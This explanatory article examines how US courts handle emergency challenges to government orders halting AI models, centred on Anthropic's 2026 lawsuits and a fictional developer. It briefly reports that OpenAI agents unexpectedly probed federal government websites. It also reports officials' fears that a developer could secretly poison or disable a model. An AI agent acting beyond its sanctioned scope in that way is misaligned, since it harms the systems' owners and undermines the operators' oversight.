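# Court injunctions and emergency procedure in challenges to AI halt orders

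## What a halt order is and how a US court can suspend one

A halt order is a government command that a named developer, or a class of developers, stop training, releasing or serving an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In the United States, a company that receives one can challenge it in federal court. A full lawsuit takes months or years, so the parties first argue over whether the judge should suspend the order while the case goes on. Lawyers call such a suspension emergency or interim relief. The law that governs it, which was not written with AI in mind, comes from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a few Supreme Court decisions, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets how federal agencies make rules and orders and how courts review them.

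A halt order can stop a training run, a release, or access to a model already in use. A training run is the computation that produces a model, often taking weeks or months on thousands of chips. Stopping one leaves the developer with an unfinished model and idle hardware. Blocking a release keeps a finished model from customers who do not have it yet. Cutting off access takes away something people already rely on, so it immediately harms people outside the company. The legal authority for these orders may also differ, since a statute about selling or exporting a product does not necessarily cover computation inside a company's own data center.

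By early December 2026, no US authority appeared to have halted a training run. The nearest government action restricted access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic then suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reported that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The prominent stop to training that year was a company's own decision. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses AI model training after agents probe government websites*, reported that OpenAI had paused work on its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal sites. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government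 sites* (2026) reported that the decision came only hours after the company disclosed the incidents.

How a court would treat an order to stop training therefore has to be predicted from similar cases. The closest are two that Anthropic brought in March 2026 against the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, and Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defense work. The suits concern government purchasing, and no party disputes Anthropic's right to run its models, but they show how emergency relief works in a case involving an AI company.

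### Rules, orders and final action

The procedure an agency must follow depends on whether a halt is a rule or an order. A rule sets general policy for the future, and an agency that adopts one must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and then wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. An order decides the legal position of particular parties. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, explains in its guide *Administrative Procedure Act* that agencies issue most orders through informal adjudication, for which the APA prescribes "virtually no procedures". Agencies must hold trial-type hearings only where another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing.

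A ban on training above a set amount of computing power, addressed to every developer, would be a rule, while a letter telling one company to stop one run looks like an order. But the letter arguably also fits the definition of a rule in the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which includes agency statements of "general or particular applicability and future effect". The letter applies to a particular company and governs what it may do in the future. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) traces "or particular" to a wish to cover matters like rate-setting and corporate reorganizations, which favors treating a single-company halt as an order. A developer would still have a reason to argue that the halt is a rule, since the agency would then have to justify any failure to provide notice and comment. Sending the same letter to five companies on the same day would invite that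 argument.

Courts can generally review only final agency action. ACUS's *Judicial Review of Agency Action* gives the usual test, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must determine rights or obligations or carry legal consequences. A written directive to shut down a cluster by midnight easily meets this test. A phone call in which an official urges a pause may not, even if the company feels similar pressure. An informal statement can still be final action. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Rita Lin treated a social media post by Hegseth as final action because he had written that its ban on doing business with Anthropic took effect immediately and that the decision was final. She did so even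 though the government's own lawyer had told her that the ban had no legal effect.

Under the APA's review chapter, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints as *Judicial Review* (2019), a developer can sue without first appealing inside the agency unless a statute requires that appeal, or an agency rule requires it and suspends the action in the meantime. Where Congress has named a particular court for a type of case, the developer must normally sue there. Anthropic therefore had two lawsuits. The Department had issued designations under two procurement statutes, and a challenge to one of them belonged in the federal appeals court in Washington. The chapter does not apply where another statute precludes review or where the law leaves a matter wholly to the agency's discretion. The APA applies to agencies, which makes a directive from the President personally harder to challenge.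 Anthropic challenged one through ultra vires review, the narrow review of a claim that officials acted plainly beyond their legal powers, but Judge Lin found constitutional grounds sufficient and did not decide that claim.

On the merits, a court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or skips a legally required procedure, unless the procedural error made no difference to the outcome. For a halt order, the first question is probably whether a statute lets the agency stop the activity. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges answer such questions themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They review matters of judgment more leniently, but the agency must still examine the relevant data and connect the facts rationally to its choice.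 ACUS lists failure to consider alternatives and disproportionate sanctions among the grounds on which courts have reversed agencies. A developer would use both against a total shutdown where closer monitoring might have been enough.

A developer that proves its case can get vacatur, which cancels the unlawful action, but only at the end of the lawsuit, when the halted model may already be obsolete.

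### The forms of emergency relief

The quickest tool is a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short-term court order that keeps the situation unchanged until a fuller hearing. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65, a judge may issue one without notice to the other side if sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before the opponent can be heard, and the applicant's lawyer certifies in writing any efforts to give notice and the reasons for not requiring it. Under Rule 65(b)(2), a no-notice TRO lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a like period for good cause or the opponent consents to a longer extension. The judge must schedule the injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, and the opponent can move to dissolve the order on two days' notice. The no-notice route seems unlikely to matter much against a federal agency, because government lawyers are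 easy to reach and few judges would want to lift an order about a dangerous model without hearing from them.

A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and a judge can grant one only after notice to the other side. The choice between it and a temporary restraining order is partly a matter of case management. Anthropic asked for both, and Judge Lin treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction so that the government could respond and the parties could build a fuller record. An injunction binds the defendants, their officers and employees, and, under Rule 65(d), anyone who acts in concert with them after receiving actual notice. The party that wins the injunction normally has to post security against the harm it might do if it was granted by mistake. Judge Lin set the security at $100 because she had seen no evidence that her order would cost the government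 anything. The amount might be harder to set if a judge were asked to let training continue on a model feared to be dangerous.

Section 705 of the APA allows a reviewing court to issue a stay, which suspends the halt itself, whereas an injunction directs officials not to enforce it. The court may postpone the effective date of an agency action, or preserve the parties' status or rights, to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. The agency may also postpone its own action if it finds that justice so requires, so a developer loses little by asking it to.

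The difference is slight for an order against one company, but it could matter a great deal for a halt that covers a whole class of developers, because in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, argues that section 705 stays are not subject to that limit, since postponing an effective date postpones it for everyone. If that is right, one developer's suit could suspend the halt for all its competitors too. The article concedes that the separate power to preserve "status or rights" might be read more narrowly.

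Appeals courts can grant a stay pending review, which either the developer or the government may request. Where Congress has sent a type of case straight to an appeals court, the developer asks that court to suspend the halt. Anthropic did this in its Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where three D.C. Circuit judges refused the stay but expedited the case. Where the case began in a district court and the developer won an injunction there, the government can ask the appeals court to suspend the injunction, which would put the halt back in force.

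Even a stay motion takes days to brief and decide, so courts use an administrative stay, a brief freeze that gives judges time to read the papers before they rule and requires no finding about who is likely to win. Judge Lin delayed her injunction for seven days, without objection from Anthropic, so that the government could seek an emergency stay from the appeals court. A developer could therefore win its motion and still have to keep its chips idle for another week.

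### The four factors

Judges decide requests for a TRO, a preliminary injunction or a stay by asking nearly the same four questions. The standard test for injunctions comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a challenge to the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that it will probably win on the merits, that it will probably (not just possibly) suffer irreparable harm if the court does nothing in the meantime, that the balance of equities (the hardship to each side) favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The leading case on stays is *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which concerned a deportation. It told judges to consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing of likely success, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, how a stay would injure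 others, and where the public interest lies. When the government is the opposing party, courts consider its injury and the public interest together.

Suppose that on a Friday evening the Secretary of Commerce orders a fictional developer, Harrow AI, to stop training a model by midnight. The one-page order cites a general national security statute and describes a government test in which an early version of the model gave workable help with making a pathogen. Harrow sues on Saturday.

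To show that it is likely to succeed, Harrow would argue that the statute never mentions training, that the order does not explain why supervision would not be enough, and that the company was not heard first. The government would reply that Congress deliberately chose broad words and that the test result is reason enough for the order. Harrow would be wise to lead with the argument that the statute does not authorize the halt, because winning only on the lack of a hearing might not lift it. In *Winter*, the plaintiffs' underlying claim was that the Navy had to prepare an environmental impact statement, and the Court saw no basis for stopping the sonar while the Navy prepared it. By the same logic, a judge who agreed only that Harrow deserved a hearing could order Commerce to hold one next week and leave the halt in place.

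Irreparable harm means injury that a later judgment or payment could not repair. Lost revenue ordinarily does not qualify, but Harrow would argue that its losses do because the APA permits suits only for relief other than money damages, so it could not recover the cost of idle chips even if it won. Harrow would add that its rivals are still training. The government would respond that engineers can restart a run from a saved copy, and it would cite *Nken*, where the Court held that deportation is not automatically irreparable because a person who wins the case can come back.

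The judge would next consider the balance of equities. Harrow would describe a few more weeks of training, under any monitoring the judge wants, as a small risk. The government would file sworn statements from senior officials about what a finished model could do if someone stole it. Such statements persuaded the Court in *Winter*, where it gave great deference to naval officers' professional judgment but added that military interests do not always prevail. Harrow would argue that Commerce officials judging a new technology have no comparable expertise. The judge would weigh the public interest together with the government's injury. Harrow would argue that the public has an interest in agencies obeying the law, and the government would cite the public's interest in avoiding the pathogen.

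Courts do not simply add up the factors. Under *Nken*, likely success and irreparable injury are the most critical, yet the Court in *Winter* ruled for the Navy on the balance of equities and the public interest alone, without deciding whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. The D.C. Circuit did the same in Anthropic's case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, defended a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim could offset a weaker showing of harm, but ACUS reads the majority opinion as leaving little room for this. Harrow could therefore have a much stronger legal argument and still spend the months before judgment with its training run halted.

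Some argue that a developer would win quickly because no existing statute plainly lets an agency stop a training run. Others expect judges to defer to an official warning of catastrophe and leave the halt in force while the case proceeds. Still others think the outcome depends on a statute that Congress has not yet written.

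## The view that a developer would win quickly

An agency that orders a halt within hours will probably have a doubtful legal basis and little evidence on record, and it will not have heard from the developer. Those who expect a quick win think a judge would see these weaknesses at the first hearing, find that the developer faced losses no later judgment could compensate, and suspend the halt within days or weeks. Their best evidence is Anthropic's case in San Francisco. The government invoked national security, but Anthropic still had an injunction 17 days after it sued. Five months later Judge Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims.

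### From the February posts to the injunction

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Department of War told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

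In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man cited a statute. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 by signing a determination under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems.

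Anthropic sued on March 9. According to the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin held a conference the next day, gave the government until March 17 to respond and Anthropic until March 20 to reply, and heard argument on March 24. Anthropic first saw the memorandum behind its designation when the government filed it with the March 17 brief. Three days later, the company filed two sworn statements disputing the memorandum.

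At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that he knew of no statute authorizing the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and of no way for Anthropic to alter its product without the Department's consent. When Judge Lin asked why Hegseth had announced a ban with no legal effect, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." He still would not agree to an injunction against the ban, and she treated that refusal as a reason to find the threat immediate. A lawyer defending a halt order that officials wrote overnight could expect similar questions, also within two weeks.

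Judge Lin granted the injunction on March 26. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed on its First Amendment and APA claims, and on its claim that the government should have heard from it before acting. Anthropic presented evidence that three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed close to signing, and its chief financial officer projected that it could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of 2026 revenue. The government suggested that Anthropic could recover money by suing for breach of contract, but Judge Lin disagreed because the company was challenging policies that shut it out of future work, and a contract claim would not cover that loss.

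Her seven-day delay ran out on April 2. The government filed a notice of appeal that day, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). It never asked the appeals court for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the parallel case. Counting the delay, Anthropic waited 24 days after filing suit, and 34 days after the two posts, for an injunction to take effect. That is fast for federal litigation, but if a developer's chips sat idle that long, the lost time could equal a large part of a training run.

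### The August judgment

On August 27 Judge Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a court grants without a trial when no fact that matters is in dispute. By then the government had filed its full administrative record, the materials an agency says it relied on. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called that record "slim". The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, dated the memorandum March 2, three days after the two posts.

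Michael's main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and that the Department tests and approves each new model before using it.

The government then changed its reasons. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had replied, he submitted a second declaration in which he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

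Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the July 30 hearing for the legal site Lawfare, reported that the government's lawyer now based the case on trust. He argued that a rifle can be taken apart and inspected, but a frontier model is opaque, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. When Judge Lin asked for articulable facts, he cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, an executive's question to another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and the company's decision to take the dispute public. Judge Lin concluded in August that the concern about opacity applied to any AI vendor, and that only the questions and the public criticism were particular to Anthropic.

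Judge Lin also held that the designation did not fit the statute. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and could not see how openly insisting on contract terms was such an act. She said she would reach the same result even if she gave the Department maximum deference.

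Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The statute requires the Secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he considered and why they were not reasonably available. Hegseth had signed a statement that none were, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. A regulation also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision anyway. Judge Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with more complete information.

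She applied the test from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision in finding the designation arbitrary and capricious. An agency fails that test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence or is too implausible to be a product of expertise. A court may also reject a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept an explanation that did not match the record of how the agency had decided.

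The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Court saw nothing wrong with an official preferring an outcome before the agency has finished its review. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question. Michael wrote his memorandum on the first business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Other conduct was also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened days earlier to declare Anthropic essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judges reviewing agency action normally look only at the agency's record, but Judge Lin admitted the email because she had found significant evidence of bad faith without it.

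A developer facing a halt would probably copy another of Anthropic's APA claims, which relied on 5 U.S.C. § 558(b). Under that provision, an agency may impose a sanction or issue an order only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it and as authorized by law. Judge Lin found that nine agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Energy, had violated it when they cut off Anthropic on the President's or Hegseth's instructions. She made no such finding against five others because the record did not show that their steps were final.

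Section 558(b) seems to fit a halt that has no statute behind it, because an agency that stops a training run on the President's word alone would have to show that Congress gave it that power. But Judge Lin did not go that far, and held the agencies' orders unlawful because they carried out an unconstitutional directive. She also rejected the ultra vires claim against the President's directive, which she had left undecided in March, because Anthropic's passing references to procurement laws did not prove it. A developer halted by presidential directive would do better to name the agency that enforces it and challenge that agency's authority.

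The government asked her to send the matter back to the Department without canceling anything. She instead canceled the designation and Hegseth's ban. She also issued a permanent injunction, partly because cancellation alone would not stop agencies from acting on the President's directive again. She refused to delay the injunction for another seven days, noting that the government had obeyed her first injunction for more than five months and had not identified any harm from it.

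Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The August ruling was still in effect on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from San Francisco, but the judges there could find it persuasive.

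### What the First Amendment claim added

Anthropic's strongest claim was retaliation. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it shows all three, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it lawfully could have. Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the same post that imposed the ban, and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

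A First Amendment retaliation claim speeds up emergency relief because it helps the company on all four factors. In the Ninth Circuit, the loss of a constitutional right counts as irreparable harm in itself, so the company does not have to prove first that its financial losses are beyond repair. A likely constitutional violation also weighs heavily in the company's favor on the balance of harms and the public interest. On the merits, the burden shifts to the government to show what it would have done anyway, which is harder if it acted in a hurry and has few documents. Judges also defer less, because the considerable weight they give to officials' security judgments does not extend to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

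A halted developer would start from a better position than Anthropic did in one respect. Courts give the government more room to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors, under a balancing test named after *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). The government wanted Judge Lin to use that test. She declined, because a public blacklist goes well beyond managing contracts, and added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. Parloff reported that the government's lawyer had told Lin in July that *Pickering* would not apply if the government were exercising a more general regulatory power, and a halt order is an exercise of regulatory power.

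A retaliation claim requires speech that provoked the government, so Harrow AI, the fictional developer halted over a pathogen test, would have no such claim if it had never quarreled with the administration. It could try arguing that training a model, or serving its outputs, is itself protected speech. The San Francisco rulings would give that argument little support. Judge Lin relied on public statements about AI policy by Amodei and Anthropic, and she did not rule on Anthropic's separate theories that the government had discriminated against its speech because of content or viewpoint.

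Suppose instead that Harrow's chief executive had attacked the administration's AI policy on television the week before the halt. The closest guide is *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case that Judge Lin distinguished in both of her orders. The union had challenged an executive order and relied on hostile remarks in the talking points that accompanied it. The appeals court found no retaliation because the order contained no retaliatory language, had a legitimate national security basis, and would have been issued anyway. A dated test report showing that Harrow's model had helped with a pathogen would make the halt similar to that order. That would change if the Secretary of Commerce then posted that the company had been taught a lesson.

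### What would carry over to a sincere safety halt

Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 is the part of the case that applies best to Harrow, because it did not depend on anyone's motive. She found that the conduct before her did not fit the statute's words, even though the Secretary of War said national security was at stake. A judge could reach the same conclusion about an order to Harrow under a general security statute, even if officials sincerely feared the model. But section 3252 contains a definition that Anthropic could show it fell outside, and a broadly worded statute might leave Harrow less room for that argument. Two of the three judges in Washington also accepted the government's position under the companion statute.

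Her reasoning about alternatives would apply in part. Section 3252 requires written findings about less intrusive measures, and another statute may not. But she also held that ignoring those measures was arbitrary and capricious, partly because Congress had told the Department to consider them. Harrow could argue that monitoring, or a pause at the next checkpoint, was such an obvious option that any agency had to address it. A sincere agency could easily answer that argument with a page explaining why officials had rejected each option.

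The argument about the thin record is harder to apply to Harrow. The four-page record was inadequate mainly because it contained a basic error and Michael wrote it after Hegseth had announced the result. If government scientists had tested Harrow's model on Thursday and written up the result before the order went out on Friday, the record might be just as short but much stronger. Harrow's engineers could still correct mistakes about how the model works, as Anthropic's did, and a developer will usually know its own system better than the agency does. But they would find it harder to disprove a prediction about what the finished model could do.

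Haste counted against Hegseth because nothing had changed. The Department had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for another six months. By contrast, an agency that acts one day after an alarming test can explain its speed. Judge Lin inferred pretext from a combination of unusual circumstances, most of which would be absent from a halt ordered in good faith. But officials could recreate some of them, for example by ordering a model off the market as too dangerous while negotiating to put it on their ordinary office systems.

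Harrow's losses would be as hard to recover as Anthropic's, but perhaps harder to prove. Anthropic could name customers who had left. Harrow would have similar evidence within days if it had to withdraw a model, but if it had to stop a training run, its evidence would mostly be idle chips and engineers' estimates of lost time.

The analogy is weakest on the harm to the government. The Department could protect itself from Claude by not using it, and the injunction left it free to do so. Its lawyer told Judge Lin in July that the Department was still winding down its use and expected to finish by September 30. An injunction for Harrow would restart the training that officials feared, and they would have no other way to protect themselves. The refusal of a second seven-day delay is also a poor precedent, because it rested on five months in which an injunction had done no visible damage. A government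 that lost at the first hearing on a training halt would have no such history against it, so a judge would probably give it at least a few days to reach the appeals court.

A quick win might also be short-lived. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer argued that the Department could fix any procedural defects and would probably reach the same decision. Anthropic was protected from a repeat decision because Judge Lin had found the designation wrong in substance, and had found retaliation as well. If a judge faulted only the reasons Commerce had given, Harrow could restart its run and receive a better-documented halt within days.

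## The view that courts would leave an urgent halt in force

Others doubt that a developer would win even temporary relief. If a judge were asked to lift a halt on a model the government calls dangerous, they expect the judge would leave the halt in force, hear the case quickly, and decide later whether officials had the power to impose it. Their best evidence is Anthropic's second case, in Washington, over a designation that arose from the same dispute as its San Francisco case. The company lost its emergency motion in Washington in April 2026 and the whole case in September.

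The argument for deference starts from how little a judge can learn in a few days. In Harrow's case, government scientists would have run the pathogen test, and intelligence officials might know who was trying to steal the model. Some of that evidence would be classified. The judge would have sworn statements from experts who disagree, and no technical training for choosing between them. Harrow's engineers could help, but they have a financial interest in the answer and may know nothing about the people who want to misuse the model.

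Judges also do not answer to voters. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes the group's argument that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the public. Someone defending a halt could make the same argument about deciding how much risk of catastrophe the country should accept.

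Wrongly lifting the halt could also do more lasting harm than wrongly leaving it in force. If the judge wrongly leaves it in force, Harrow loses time and money and then restarts its run from a saved copy. If the judge wrongly lifts it, Harrow may finish the model and someone may steal it before an appeals court can act, and no later ruling could undo the theft. A judge who thought Harrow would probably win might therefore still refuse to lift the halt.

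This reasoning depends on the danger being real, and an official could claim the same danger for almost any powerful model. If the claim were enough, almost no developer of a powerful model could get emergency relief. Courts also defer less on whether a statute allows the halt, a question that judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*.

### Section 4713 and its urgent procedure

Hegseth signed two designations of Anthropic on March 3, 2026, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Judge Lin reviewed, and one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit explained in its September opinion that the 2018 act lets an agency head bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and related subcontracts to keep risky information technology out of government systems.

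Normally, the agency head must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would reasonably do. Under Section 4713(c), an agency head who determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action may "temporarily delay" the notice. The agency head must still give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with the urgent problem.

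Hegseth used the urgent procedure. Anthropic learned of his determination by email on March 4, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the court's opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. Two days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

A supplier has 60 days after notification to seek review, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the case. Anthropic therefore could not choose its court, and no trial judge would question the government's lawyer about the facts within two weeks, as Judge Lin had done. The government also suggested that the review provision gave the appeals court no power to grant a stay. The judges refused the stay for other reasons and did not decide that point. If the government is right, an exclusion under this statute remains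 in force until the final ruling, however weak the agency's case looks at the start.

### The stay denial of April 8

Anthropic filed its petition on March 9 and its emergency motion late on March 11. According to the D.C. Circuit docket, the government answered on March 19 and Anthropic replied on March 23. On the evening of March 26, the day Judge Lin granted her injunction, Anthropic sent the appeals judges a letter about new legal authorities. The judges refused the stay on April 8, four weeks after the motion.

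The D.C. Circuit judges accepted in an unsigned statement that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it had documented potentially large losses that it could not recover even if it won. But they regarded its constitutional injuries as mainly financial too. They reasoned that an earlier hearing would have helped Anthropic only by letting it keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown that the dispute was deterring it from speaking. They also cited signs that the dispute had helped its business, including a message in which Amodei told employees that the company was second in the App Store.

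The judges gave more weight to the military's interests than to what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They thought a stay would require the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical AI services during a major ongoing conflict. They pointed out that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, that the two had recently disagreed about which military uses the existing terms allowed, and that Amodei had publicly accused the Department of lying. They also cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld the President's restrictions on entry from several countries, as a reason not to override national security judgments lightly.

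Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao did not consider whether Anthropic was likely to win. They called the legal questions novel and difficult, including what makes a national security interest urgent enough for the shortened procedure, and found little precedent. None recorded a dissent. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* argued that the order did not endorse what Hegseth had done. That is right about the law, but the order still left the designation in force. Five months later, Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorize the designation. Her votes suggest that a judge may decline to suspend an agency's action despite having serious doubts about the agency's power, or before coming to have them.

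The judges' view of the balance is open to challenge. The Department had given itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it was already prolonging its dealings with a supplier it did not want, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in its motion. The Department could also have tried to end its contracts through ordinary procurement channels, without calling the company a security risk, and suspending the designation would not obviously have prevented that.

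The judges gave Anthropic a faster schedule instead of a stay. They heard argument on May 19 and then asked for more briefs. In June they combined the case with a second Anthropic petition and ordered another round of briefs. They decided the case on September 25, 200 days after Anthropic filed and five days before the Department expected to finish removing Claude. A victory for Anthropic could have reopened future contracts, but it would have come too late to keep Claude in use. A developer with a halted training run would face the same problem, since many runs take less than 200 days.

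### The decision of September 25

At the May argument, Katsas and Rao doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth. They suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were justification enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, reported that Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The judges split the same way in September, when Katsas wrote for himself and Rao.

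The case depended on the statute's definition of supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, but Katsas relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reported that he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals deny the Department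 a function it wants. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

He then asked whether the Department had enough evidence of such a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which media reports in the record identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael had written that it raised real doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. The majority said that courts owe the Department more deference on national security assessments. Reuters' *Appeals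 court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas's concern about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

Anthropic's best factual point was that it could not reach a model once the Department had installed it. In April, lawyers at Jones Walker had thought this might decide the case. Lee, Ramsden and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Two Courts, Two Postures* that the designation would be hard to sustain if the D.C. Circuit agreed with Judge Lin on this point. But the majority reasoned that Anthropic would have influence over the military's systems even without a remote switch, because it shapes Claude's behavior through the training of each new version and the Department cannot keep using old versions forever.

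The majority also accepted Hegseth's explanation that he rejected milder measures because he preferred a clean break to the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. It held that any error in skipping the notice was harmless. The Department had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. Bot Mutiny reported that by September the majority thought Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped it. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claim to an earlier hearing.

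Under this treatment of notice, an agency that issues a halt order before hearing objections can improve its legal position by hearing them while the lawsuit is pending, provided no court suspends the order in the meantime. If Commerce heard Harrow two weeks after the halt and then confirmed its decision, Harrow's complaint about the missing notice might do little to help its case by the time a court ruled.

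Henderson dissented over the definition. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. She found support in the legislative history. In her view, the statute did not reach a contractor that openly enforced terms the government disliked. The majority can answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, but the majority's reading is very broad, since most software contains limits that its maker chose. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

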